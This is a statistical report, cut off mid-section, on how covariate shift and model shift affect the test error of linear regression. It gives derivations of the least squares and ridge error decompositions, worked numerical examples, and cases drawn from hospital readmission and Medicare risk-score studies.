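# Covariate shift and model shift in linear models: bounds on test error

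## Source, target and the error being bounded

A linear model predicts a number, such as a patient's medical costs for next year, by multiplying each recorded input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Analysts estimate the coefficients on one population, the source, and often use them on another, the target. The usual guarantees assume that the two populations are the same. When they differ, the error on the target depends on covariate shift, which is any change in the distribution of the inputs, and model shift, which is any change in how the output depends on the inputs. Work in statistics and machine learning bounds the target error in terms of the number of samples, the number of inputs and the two shifts.

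### Risk scores that move

In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, for example, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 50,000 psychiatric inpatient stays at four Boston hospitals in one health system. For each hospital, they fitted models to predict readmission within 30 days from age, sex, race, four groups of diagnoses and length of stay.

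The patients differed between hospitals, with an average age of 35 at McLean, a psychiatric hospital, and 46 at Massachusetts General. The coefficients also differed. Each extra day of stay was associated with about 1.3% higher odds of readmission at Brigham and Women's, about 1.9% lower odds at Massachusetts General, and no detectable change at McLean. When Ren and colleagues used one hospital's model in another, the average F1-score (a 0-to-1 measure that balances missed readmissions against false alarms) fell from 0.661 to 0.616. Reweighting the source patients to resemble the target's, a standard correction for covariate shift, barely changed the scores.

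Ren and colleagues conclude that the hospitals differ in more than their mix of patients. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because at three of the four hospitals the logistic regression model predicted poorly even when it was tested where it was trained. They also suggest that the coefficient's unexpected sign at Massachusetts General may come from a curved relation, with most of that hospital's patients on the falling part of the curve. A difference in inputs could then look like a difference in coefficients.

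A model can predict less well at a new hospital even when outcome rates are similar. A smaller heart-failure study, *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure*, took coefficients estimated from 366 patients at one hospital and applied them unchanged to 127 patients at another. About the same share of patients at each hospital were hospitalized within 30 days, but the model's probability of ranking a hospitalized patient above one who was not hospitalized fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and a measure of explained variation fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

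Both studies use classifiers to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The theory is simplest when the output is a number and the loss is squared error, and US Medicare provides a large example of this case. Its agency, CMS, pays private Medicare Advantage plans using a risk score, whose coefficients it estimates from the costs of people in traditional Medicare. The plans covered 33.9 million people in March 2024. According to CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024), the models lose accuracy as they age because prices, utilization, demographics and health status change. These changes include both kinds of shift. An older or sicker membership is a change in the inputs, while a rise in the price of dialysis changes what the same patient costs, and so changes a coefficient. CMS updates the models slowly; ASHE, a US society for hospital engineers, reported in April 2026 that payments for 2027 will still be based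 on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019.

### The target error of a linear model

Let $x$ be the vector of $d$ recorded inputs and $y$ the output. Suppose first that the linear model is exactly right in both populations:

$$y = x^\top \beta_S + z \ \text{ (source)}, \qquad y = x^\top \beta_T + z \ \text{ (target)},$$

where the noise $z$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ whatever the inputs are. An input that always equals 1 takes care of the intercept. The symbols are mostly those of Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*.

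| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n_S,\ n_T$ | number of labelled samples from source and target |
| $n_U$ | number of target samples with inputs only |
| $d$ | number of inputs (features) |
| $\Sigma_S,\ \Sigma_T$ | second-moment matrices of the inputs |
| $\beta_S,\ \beta_T$ | coefficients of the best linear predictor in each population |
| $\delta = \beta_S - \beta_T$ | coefficient gap |
| $\sigma^2$ | noise variance |
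| $\lambda$ | ridge penalty, the price on large coefficients during fitting |

The second-moment matrix of the target inputs is $\Sigma_T = \mathbb{E}_T[xx^\top]$. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the coordinates of $x$, and its other entries are the average products of pairs of coordinates. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top \Sigma_T u$ is the average squared component of the target inputs along $u$. When every coordinate has mean zero under the target distribution, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix.

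Now take any coefficient vector $b$, from whatever source, and use it on the target. The prediction error on one case is

$$y - x^\top b = x^\top(\beta_T - b) + z .$$

Square this and average over the target. The cross term vanishes, because the noise has mean zero at every $x$. The square of the first part averages to $(b-\beta_T)^\top \mathbb{E}_T[xx^\top](b-\beta_T)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[(y - x^\top b)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (b-\beta_T)^\top \Sigma_T\, (b-\beta_T).$$

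No choice of $b$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the expected squared error on the target. The rest is the excess target risk, which is the expected squared error of $b$ on the target minus that of the best linear predictor there. It equals $(b-\beta_T)^\top \Sigma_T (b-\beta_T)$, usually written $\|b-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T}$. An error in $b$ therefore adds a lot to the risk if the target inputs vary a lot in the direction of the error, and almost nothing if they hardly vary in that direction.

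A small example with made-up numbers has two uncorrelated inputs and the same true coefficients in both populations. The fitted coefficients are off by 0.3 and 0.1. In the source, the average squares of the inputs are 1 and 9, so the excess risk is $0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9 = 0.18$. In the target, they are 9 and 1, so the same fitted model has an excess risk of $0.09 \times 9 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.82$. The excess risk is higher because the target has more variation where the estimate is worse. This is typical, since data with little variation in a direction give an imprecise estimate of the coefficient there.

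Some analyses measure the coefficient error without weighting it by $\Sigma_T$. In *Lecture 3* of a course at Columbia University, Tian (2024) bounds the excess target risk by a constant times the ordinary squared length of the coefficient error, which shrinks like $1/n$ when the relation is shared and correctly modelled. The bound is valid because $\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_T}$ never exceeds the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_T$ times $\|v\|^2$. But the constant hides most of the effect of covariate shift, which was more than a factor of four in the example above.

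Real relations are seldom exactly linear. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) gives the standard definitions for this case. The model is well-specified, or correctly specified, if some coefficient vector reproduces $f(x)$, the expected output at $x$, at essentially every input that occurs in either population. Otherwise it is misspecified. In a misspecified model, $\beta_T$ is still defined as the vector with the smallest expected squared error on the target, but that smallest error is now $\sigma^2$ plus the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and $x^\top\beta_T$. The formula for the excess risk still holds, because the errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with every coordinate of $x$ and the cross term is again zero. Misspecification also allows $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ to differ even when $f$ is the same in both populations.

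### Bias, variance and kinds of bound

An estimate $\hat\beta$ comes from a random sample, so its excess risk is random as well. Average it over the noise in the training data, and let $\bar\beta$ be the average estimate. Adding and subtracting $\bar\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \underbrace{\|\bar\beta-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_T \operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta)\big)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

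The first term (strictly, the squared bias) is the error that would remain after averaging many fits, each with fresh noise. The second is the spread of individual fits around that average, again weighted by the target's inputs. For least squares on source data, the coefficient gap affects the bias, and a mismatch between $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ affects the variance.

Estimators trade bias against variance. A familiar example is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the coefficient vector. Lei and colleagues note that without model shift, $\lambda = 0$ gives an unbiased estimate, while a very large $\lambda$ gives an estimate near zero, with almost no variance but high bias.

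Papers also differ in the kind of bound they use. Lei and colleagues look for the estimator that minimizes the worst-case excess target risk over all true coefficient vectors of length at most $r$. This minimum is the minimax risk. Their results therefore describe the worst case over a whole set of problems, and the excess risk at a particular hospital may be much lower. Other work fixes a predictor and compares its error in the two populations. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states its aim as bounding target error by source error plus a measure of the shift. Such a bound applies to predictors of any form and covers the whole error, including the part that no linear model could remove.

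### Covariate shift and model shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and output factors into two pieces,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the output at given inputs. Under covariate shift $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Under model shift $p(y\mid x)$ changes. In a well-specified linear model with the same noise in both populations, covariate shift means $\beta_S = \beta_T$ with different input distributions, and model shift means $\delta \neq 0$. A change in the noise variance alone is also a change in $p(y\mid x)$, but it leaves the best coefficients where they were and raises or lowers only the floor.

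Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, illustrates covariate shift with smoking. Let $x$ be a person's recent smoking habits and $y$ lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but it doesn't change the risk for someone whose habits stay the same, if we ignore passive smoking, as Storkey does in this example. A correct model of risk given habits therefore needs no revision after the ban. Model shift would occur if, for example, cigarettes changed so that the same habits carried a different risk.

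Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms remain the same.

Both factors can change at once, and the Boston hospitals suggest that they often do. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, set that combination aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their pessimism is understandable for an arbitrary classifier, since the relation could change in any way at any input. In a linear model, however, the $d$ numbers in $\delta$ describe the whole change in the relation. Lei and colleagues allow both the inputs and the coefficients to differ, and derive estimators that are optimal among linear ones when the coefficient change is small.

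### Where the terms come from

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or settings observed differ by design from the population of interest. For misspecified models, he proposed weighting each observation by its importance weight, the density of its inputs in the target divided by their density in the source.

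Machine learning researchers took up the subject a few years later. A 2006 NIPS workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions led to a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and three others. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the book with the first use of the term "dataset shift", for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use.

Terminology for these shifts varies. This report uses "model shift" for any change in $p(y\mid x)$, whether or not the inputs change too, which is also the most literal name for a linear model. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list concept drift, functional relation change and class definition change as other names for it. They recommend "concept shift", but when the inputs cause the output, they restrict the term to cases where $p(x)$ stays fixed. Concept shift is still in use in 2026, and other papers write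 "regression shift" or "Y|X shift". "Conditional shift" is best avoided, because some authors use it for a change in $p(y\mid x)$ and others, including Lei and colleagues, for a change in $p(x\mid y)$. Even "covariate shift" has been used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined it as a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the opposite of its usual meaning.

### What the analyst has to work with

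How much anyone can do about either shift depends on the data from the target, and there are three situations.

With source labels only, the analyst has $n_S$ input-output pairs from the source and no data from the target, so both $\Sigma_T$ and $\beta_T$ are unknown. The analyst can estimate $\beta_S$ and the uncertainty of that estimate in each direction, but cannot say anything about target error without assuming a limit on how far the target may be from the source.

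Often the target's inputs are available before its outputs. A hospital that is about to adopt a risk score already has records of its patients, but doesn't yet know which of them will be readmitted. With $n_U$ such unlabelled samples one can estimate $\Sigma_T$ or the importance weights. Ren and colleagues estimated the weights without using the target's readmissions. They pooled the patients of two hospitals, fitted a model of which hospital each patient came from, and converted its predicted probabilities into weights. Inputs alone give no information about $\delta$, because two targets with identical patients and opposite coefficients would produce the same unlabelled data. No method can tell them apart without a further assumption.

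The analyst can estimate the coefficient gap only with some target labels as well, usually far fewer than the source has ($n_T \ll n_S$). With few labels the estimate is noisy, and the analyst has to decide how far to trust a large sample from the wrong population against a small sample from the right one. Target labels may also exist but not be fit for use. At the end of 2024, CMS was collecting cost records from Medicare Advantage plans, whose members are the target population for its payment model, but it had not finished checking the records and was still fitting the model to traditional Medicare data.

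## How the target error of least squares splits into two parts

If an analyst fits least squares to source data and uses the coefficients unchanged on the target, the expected excess target risk is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the difference between the source and target coefficients, and the second comes from estimating the source coefficients from noisy data.

### Derivation

Put the source inputs in the rows of an $n_S \times d$ matrix $X_S$, the outputs in a vector $y_S$ and the noise in a vector $z$, so that $y_S = X_S\beta_S + z$. Given the inputs, the noise terms have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and they are uncorrelated with each other. The sample second-moment matrix $\hat\Sigma_S = X_S^\top X_S/n_S$ estimates $\Sigma_S$. If it is invertible, the least squares estimate is

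$$\hat\beta = \tfrac{1}{n_S}\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}X_S^\top y_S = \beta_S + e, \qquad e = \tfrac{1}{n_S}\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}X_S^\top z .$$

Since $\beta_S = \beta_T + \delta$, the error relative to the target coefficients is $\hat\beta - \beta_T = \delta + e$. The excess target risk is the squared length of this vector, weighted by $\Sigma_T$:

$$\|\delta + e\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta + 2\,\delta^\top\Sigma_T e + e^\top\Sigma_T e .$$

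Now average over the noise, holding the source inputs fixed. The first term contains no noise and stays as it is. The middle term averages to zero, because $e$ has mean zero and multiplies a fixed vector. For the last term, the covariance of $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[ee^\top] = \tfrac{1}{n_S^2}\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}X_S^\top(\sigma^2 I)X_S\hat\Sigma_S^{-1} = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\hat\Sigma_S^{-1},$$

and the average of $e^\top\Sigma_T e$ is the trace of $\Sigma_T$ times this covariance. Therefore

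$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \underbrace{\delta^\top\Sigma_T\,\delta}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_T\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}\big)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The gap term is the squared bias. Lei and colleagues use the same fact to design estimators for model shift. With Gaussian noise, the source estimate is normally distributed around $\beta_T + \delta$ with covariance $(\sigma^2/n_S)\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}$. The target error formula doesn't need Gaussian noise, but it needs a correct linear model, because in a misspecified model the errors around the best linear predictor no longer average to zero at each input.

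### A worked example

As an example, we take two uncorrelated inputs with $\Sigma_S = \operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.1)$ and $\Sigma_T = I$, so the second input has ten times the variance in the target as in the source. We set $\sigma^2 = 1$, $n_S = 100$ and $\delta = (0,\,0.3)$, and treat $\hat\Sigma_S$ as equal to $\Sigma_S$ for now.

The variance term is $(1+1)/100 = 0.02$ on the source and $(1/1 + 1/0.1)/100 = 0.11$ on the target, where the second coefficient contributes 0.10. The gap adds $0.3^2 \times 1 = 0.09$, bringing the target total to 0.20.

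More source data shrinks only the variance term, which equals $11/n_S$, so the gap becomes the larger term once $n_S$ reaches 123. With 10,000 source samples, the total is about 0.091, of which the gap is 0.09.

The cross term is zero on average, but not in each sample. The second coefficient has a standard error of about 0.32, roughly the size of the gap between its true values in the source and the target. If the noise is Gaussian, then in about 47% of samples the fitted coefficient is closer to the true target coefficient than the true source coefficient is. An analyst can therefore get a good result on the target by luck, though this is less likely with a larger source sample.

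The same floor appears when a "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher" model instead of from real outcomes. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) analysed this case in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, where the teacher's systematic error corresponds to $\delta$. They also tested it on 231,521 credit card complaints by predicting which would end in monetary relief. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities matched the teacher's decision cost, while a student trained on real outcomes got 8% below it. The formula above doesn't apply exactly because their task was classification, but the student likewise failed to improve on a biased source of labels.

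Training on source data can be worse than having no data. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, compare a model trained on unlimited source data with one that always predicts zero. The first has excess target risk $\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta$, and the second has $\beta_T^\top\Sigma_T\beta_T$. If none of the inputs predicts the output in the target, then $\beta_T = 0$ and the zero model has no excess risk, so a model that has learned the source relation perfectly does worse.

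### Averaging over the source inputs

The formula holds for one particular set of source inputs. For an average over repeated samples, one needs the average of $\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}$, which is larger than $\Sigma_S^{-1}$, because samples that happen to have little variation in some direction raise the inverse a lot. When the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and $n_S > d+1$, the average is exactly $\frac{n_S}{n_S-d-1}\Sigma_S^{-1}$, which gives

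$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \delta^\top\Sigma_T\,\delta + \frac{\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})}{n_S-d-1}.$$

Sudjianto and Burakov prove the version with equal input distributions, where the trace is $d$. In the example, the target variance rises from $11/100$ to $11/97$, or about 0.113, which is a negligible increase. But with 90 inputs and 100 samples, the denominator is 9, and the variance is about 11 times what dividing by $n_S$ would give. The gap term is the same in every sample, so it doesn't change.

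Non-Gaussian inputs mostly increase the risk. Mourtada (2019) proves in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the worst-case risk of any estimator is at least $\sigma^2 d/(n_S-d+1)$, whatever that distribution is. The Gaussian value is only slightly higher, so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest case. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the Gaussian formula understated the risk when the inputs had heavy tails and the sample was small.

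Mourtada also shows that the worst-case risk can be infinite. Suppose one input is a 0/1 indicator for a diagnosis that 1% of source patients have. About 37% of samples of 100 patients will contain nobody with it. Such a sample gives no information about the indicator's coefficient, which could be arbitrarily large. Risk scores contain many such inputs, and for them the formula is useful only for a given sample in which $\hat\Sigma_S$ is invertible.

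### Why the two terms do not separate the two shifts

It is tempting to read the gap term as the cost of model shift and the increase in the variance term as the cost of covariate shift. But the target inputs appear in both terms. In the example, the same $\delta$ costs $0.09 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ under the source inputs and 0.09 under the target inputs. The expected excess risk in the four possible combinations is:

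| | Same coefficients | Second coefficient differs by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Target inputs | 0.110 | 0.200 |

The total increase from the top left to the bottom right is 0.18. If the inputs change first, covariate shift accounts for 0.09 of it and model shift for the other 0.09. If the coefficients change first, model shift accounts for only 0.009 and covariate shift for 0.171. Each shift's share therefore differs by $\delta^\top(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)\delta = 0.081$ between the two orders. This difference is an interaction term, which is zero if either shift is absent. The formula gives no reason to assign it to one shift or the other, so any method for attributing an observed loss to each shift needs a rule for dealing with it.

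A gap in a direction where the source inputs hardly vary adds little error on the source, so a check on source-like data would barely detect it. The same gap adds more error on a target whose inputs vary more in that direction, which is also where the source estimate is least precise. The interaction would have been negative if the second input had varied less in the target than in the source, because covariate shift would then have reduced the error from the gap.

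### Ridge regression adds a cross term

Least squares has a simple gap term because its estimate is centred on $\beta_S$. Ridge regression pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \tfrac{1}{n_S}(\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)^{-1}X_S^\top y_S .$$

Averaged over the noise, this is $(\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\Sigma_S\,\beta_S$. Writing $\hat\Sigma_S$ as $(\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)-\lambda I$ turns it into $\beta_S - \lambda(\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta_S$. Subtracting $\beta_T$ leaves the bias vector

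$$\delta - \lambda(\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\beta_S .$$

With $M = (\hat\Sigma_S+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the expected excess target risk is

$$\underbrace{\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{\lambda^2\beta_S^\top M\Sigma_T M\beta_S}_{\text{shrinkage}} - \underbrace{2\lambda\,\delta^\top\Sigma_T M\beta_S}_{\text{cross term}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T M\hat\Sigma_S M)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

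The noise produces no cross term, for the same reason as before. But the gap and the shrinkage are both fixed vectors, so averaging over the noise does not remove their product. The variance does not depend on $\delta$, as Nguyen and colleagues point out for the high-dimensional version of this formula.

The cross term can have either sign. In the same example with $\lambda$ set to $0.1$, source coefficients of $(1,\,0.6)$ and $(1,\,-0.6)$ with a gap of $(0,\,0.3)$ give target coefficients of $(1,\,0.3)$ and $(1,\,-0.9)$, respectively.

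| | Gap | Shrinkage | Contribution of cross term | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, either case | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, target coefficient 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ridge, target coefficient −0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The penalty halves the second coefficient. When the source value is 0.6, this moves the estimate to 0.3 on average, exactly the target value. When the source value is −0.6, the estimate moves to −0.3, while the target value is −0.9. Shrinkage helps in the first case because the target coefficient lies between zero and the source coefficient, and hurts in the second because the target coefficient is further from zero than the source coefficient. The analyst cannot determine from source data alone which case applies.

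Some bounds avoid the problem by dropping the cross term and enlarging the others. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) derives a cross term of the same form for the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest coefficient vector that fits every training point exactly. Its upper bound, which holds for any draw of the noise, is four times the gap term plus four times the shrinkage term plus twice the noise term. For the average over the noise, doubling the gap and shrinkage terms is enough. In the ridge example, doubling them bounds the squared bias by about 0.38. This is close to the true value of 0.37 in the unfavourable case, but far above the true value in the favourable case, which is below 0.01.

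For small penalties the cross term matters more than the shrinkage term, because it grows like $\lambda$ and the shrinkage term like $\lambda^2$. Without model shift, a small penalty always lowers the expected error, because it reduces the variance and adds almost no bias. With model shift, a small penalty can raise the error. When the target coefficient is −0.9, even a tiny penalty does so, and a slightly negative one, which enlarges the coefficients, lowers the error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, give an example with little noise, twice as many samples as inputs, and target coefficients twice as large as the source's. The best penalty in that example is negative, which could not happen without a shift when there are more samples than inputs.

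We can also write the bias vector as $M\hat\Sigma_S\,\delta - \lambda M\beta_T$, where the first term is the part of the gap that remains after ridge shrinkage and the second is the shrinkage of the target coefficients. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) uses this kind of split for coefficients that drift over time, where each past observation has its own gap from the present. In the example, half of the gap remains after shrinkage, so the gap term is 0.0225 instead of 0.09, and the other terms change so that the total stays the same. The size of the "model shift part" of a ridge error therefore depends on how we group the terms.

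### A change in the noise level

So far the noise variance has been the same in both populations. If it is $\sigma_S^2$ in the source and $\sigma_T^2$ in the target, the expected squared error of least squares on the target is

$$\sigma_T^2 + \delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta + \tfrac{\sigma_S^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}).$$

Source noise affects how well the analyst can estimate the coefficients, while target noise affects only the floor. In the example, raising the target noise variance from 1 to 1.5 raises the squared error from 1.20 to 1.70 but leaves the excess risk at 0.20. Doubling the source noise variance instead raises the excess risk to 0.31. Patil and colleagues group the error from the gap with the target noise as "irreducible error", since the penalty affects neither. The average squared error on the target can't separate the two either, because an extra 0.09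 of noise variance would raise it as much as the gap does. An analyst with target labels can also check whether the errors vary systematically with the second input, which only the gap would cause.

A quieter source can make up for a coefficient gap while samples are small. Suppose the input distributions are equal and Gaussian, and the analyst can have $n$ samples from either population. Sudjianto and Burakov show that source data gives the lower risk if and only if

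$$\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta < \frac{d\,(\sigma_T^2-\sigma_S^2)}{n-d-1}.$$

When there are two inputs, the gap between the source and target models adds 0.09 to the target error, and the noise variance is 0.25 in the source and 1 in the target, the source sample gives a lower target error for up to 19 observations. From 20 observations on, the target sample gives a lower error.

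## When a change in inputs looks like a change in coefficients

The formulas above take the coefficient gap $\delta$ as given. But $\delta$ can be nonzero even when the output depends on the inputs in the same way in both populations. The same change can also count as covariate shift in one dataset and model shift in another. Sometimes the source does not determine $\delta$.

### A curved relation

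Let $y = x^2$ exactly, with no noise, and let an analyst fit a straight line. The input is uniform on $[0,1]$ in the source and on $[1,2]$ in the target. Since $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both, this is pure covariate shift. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$, which in the source is

$$\frac{\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac1{12}} = 1,$$

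and the intercept is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac16$. In the target, the same calculation gives a slope of 3 and an intercept of $-\tfrac{13}{6}$.

| Line | Mean squared error, source | Mean squared error, target |
|---|---|---|
| $x - 1/6$ (best in the source) | 0.0056 | 1.339 |
| $3x - 13/6$ (best in the target) | 1.339 | 0.0056 |
| $2x - 1/2$ (a compromise) | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The gap term from the previous section accounts for nearly all of the loss. Compared with the best line for the target, the source line has a slope 2 too low and an intercept 2 too high, so $\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta = \mathbb{E}_T[(2-2x)^2] = 4/3$. The best line itself has an error of 0.0056, which brings the total to 1.339.

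In general, let $f(x)$ be the expected output and $a_T(x) = f(x) - x^\top\beta_T$ the error of the best target line at $x$, which Lei and colleagues call the approximation error. Substituting $f(x) = x^\top\beta_T + a_T(x)$ into $\beta_S = \Sigma_S^{-1}\mathbb{E}_S[x f(x)]$ gives

$$\delta = \Sigma_S^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_S[x\,a_T(x)].$$

The average of $x\,a_T(x)$ is zero over the target, because $\beta_T$ is the best fit there, but it is usually nonzero over the source. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show that among populations with the same $f$, the least squares coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if $f$ is nonlinear. In *Models as Approximations II* (2016), they build on this by defining a coefficient as well-specified if it does not depend on the input distribution, a definition that also covers other kinds of regression.

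Two studies with the same inputs, output and model can therefore report different coefficients without contradicting each other. Buja and colleagues point out that the cause is easy to see with one input, but with several it can be almost impossible to diagnose from published summaries that describe each input separately. The Boston researchers suspected that a curve of this kind explained the unexpected sign of the coefficient for length of stay at Massachusetts General.

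The fit within one population may barely show that the relation is curved. In the example, the source line explains 94% of the variance of $y$ in the source, and the target line explains 99% in the target. Over a range of width $h$, the best line through $x^2$ has a mean squared error of $h^4/180$, so halving the range divides the error by 16, and a strongly curved relation can look straight in a source with a narrow range of inputs.

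Curvature also adds variance, because a line fitted to a curve depends on which values of $x$ are sampled, even when the output has no noise. The earlier variance formula omits this effect and gives zero in that case. With 100 noise-free source points, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is negligible next to the gap of 2.

If the analyst adds $x^2$ as an input, the coefficients become the same in both populations and $\delta$ disappears. A partial fix is possible when some linear predictor is close to $f$ at every input. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this condition because it guarantees that at least one predictor does well on both populations. The compromise line in the table has an error of at most 0.5 on $[0,2]$, but least squares on source data will not produce it because $x -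 1/6$ fits the source better. Importance weights can move the fit towards the target, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends for misspecified models, but in this example the source has no points in the target's range to weight.

### A variable nobody recorded

Now let the relation be exactly linear in two inputs,

$$y = x + z + \text{noise}, \qquad z = \rho x + u,$$

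where $u$ has mean zero whatever $x$ is. If the analyst records only $x$, substituting for $z$ gives $y = (1+\rho)x + u + \text{noise}$, so the slope on $x$ is $1+\rho$. Here $x$ might be a patient's age and $z$ an unrecorded measure of frailty, which rises with age more steeply at some hospitals than at others.

Suppose that $\rho$ is $0.5$ in the source and $-0.5$ in the target, while $x$ has mean zero and variance 1 in both. An analyst who records only $x$ finds no change in the inputs and a slope that falls from 1.5 to 0.5. This is pure model shift, and it adds 1 to the target error. An analyst who records both inputs finds that both coefficients are 1 in each population and that the correlation between $x$ and $z$ has changed sign. This is pure covariate shift, with no gap term. Both descriptions are correct, because the distinction between the two shifts always depends on which inputs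 are recorded.

An unrecorded variable can also cause both shifts at once. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study a model in which a hidden vector $e$ affects both the inputs and the output, and only its distribution differs between populations:

$$x = \Theta q + \Delta e + w, \qquad y = x^\top\beta + \gamma^\top e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $q$ is a hidden factor with the same distribution in both populations, $w$ is noise in the inputs, and $\Theta$ and $\Delta$ are fixed matrices. The best linear coefficients in a population are

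$$\beta + \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]\,\gamma,$$

where $\Sigma$ and $\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$ both belong to that population. With a single input $x = e + w$, where $w$ has variance 1, and with $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the slope is $1 + v/(v+1)$ when $e$ has variance $v$. If $v$ rises from 1 to 9, the variance of $x$ rises from 2 to 10 and the slope from 1.5 to 1.9. The gap of 0.4 then adds $0.16 \times 10 = 1.6$ to the target error.

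Importance weights on $x$ cannot correct this, because they can make the source inputs look like the target's, but the source outputs would still follow the source relation. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues show that when the hidden variables are Gaussian with mean zero, $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ is linear with these coefficients, so the model is well-specified in each population but differs between them. This case differs from the curve $y = x^2$, where $p(y\mid x)$ stayed the same and only the best-fitting line changed.

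Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden causes of this kind usually affect both inputs and output. If a hidden variable affected only the inputs, changes in it would cause only covariate shift. In one simulation, they fitted a linear regression to several populations that differed in the average of a hidden variable. Within each population $y$ rose with $x$, but the fitted line sloped downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Adding summaries of each population's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles of $x$, recovered the upward slope. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions further. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) also say in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that model shift is common in tabular data because variables are missing.

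Recording more variables doesn't always help. Suppose that $y = x + e$ in both populations, where $e$ is independent of $x$ and has variance 1, and that $x$ has the same distribution in both. With $x$ as the only input, there is neither covariate shift nor model shift. Now add a lab test that measures $w = y + m$, where the independent error $m$ has variance 1 in the source and 4 in the target, where the equipment is worse. The best coefficients on $(x, w)$ are $(0.5,\,0.5)$ in the source and $(0.8,\,0.2)$ in the target, because the test is noisier there. Adding the test cuts the squared error in the source from 1 to 0.5, but the same fitted model has a squared error of 1.25 in the target, compared with 1 using $x$ alone. Whether an extra input removes or creates model shift depends on how it relates to the output in each population.

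### Directions matter more than densities

In the example with $y = x^2$, the source and target ranges did not overlap, which might seem to be the cause of the failure. Keep the same ranges but let the true relation be a straight line plus noise. The coefficients are then equal in both populations, and with an intercept and a slope to estimate, the second-moment matrices are

$$\Sigma_S = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1/2\\ 1/2 & 1/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_T = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3/2\\ 3/2 & 7/3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1}) = 14.$$

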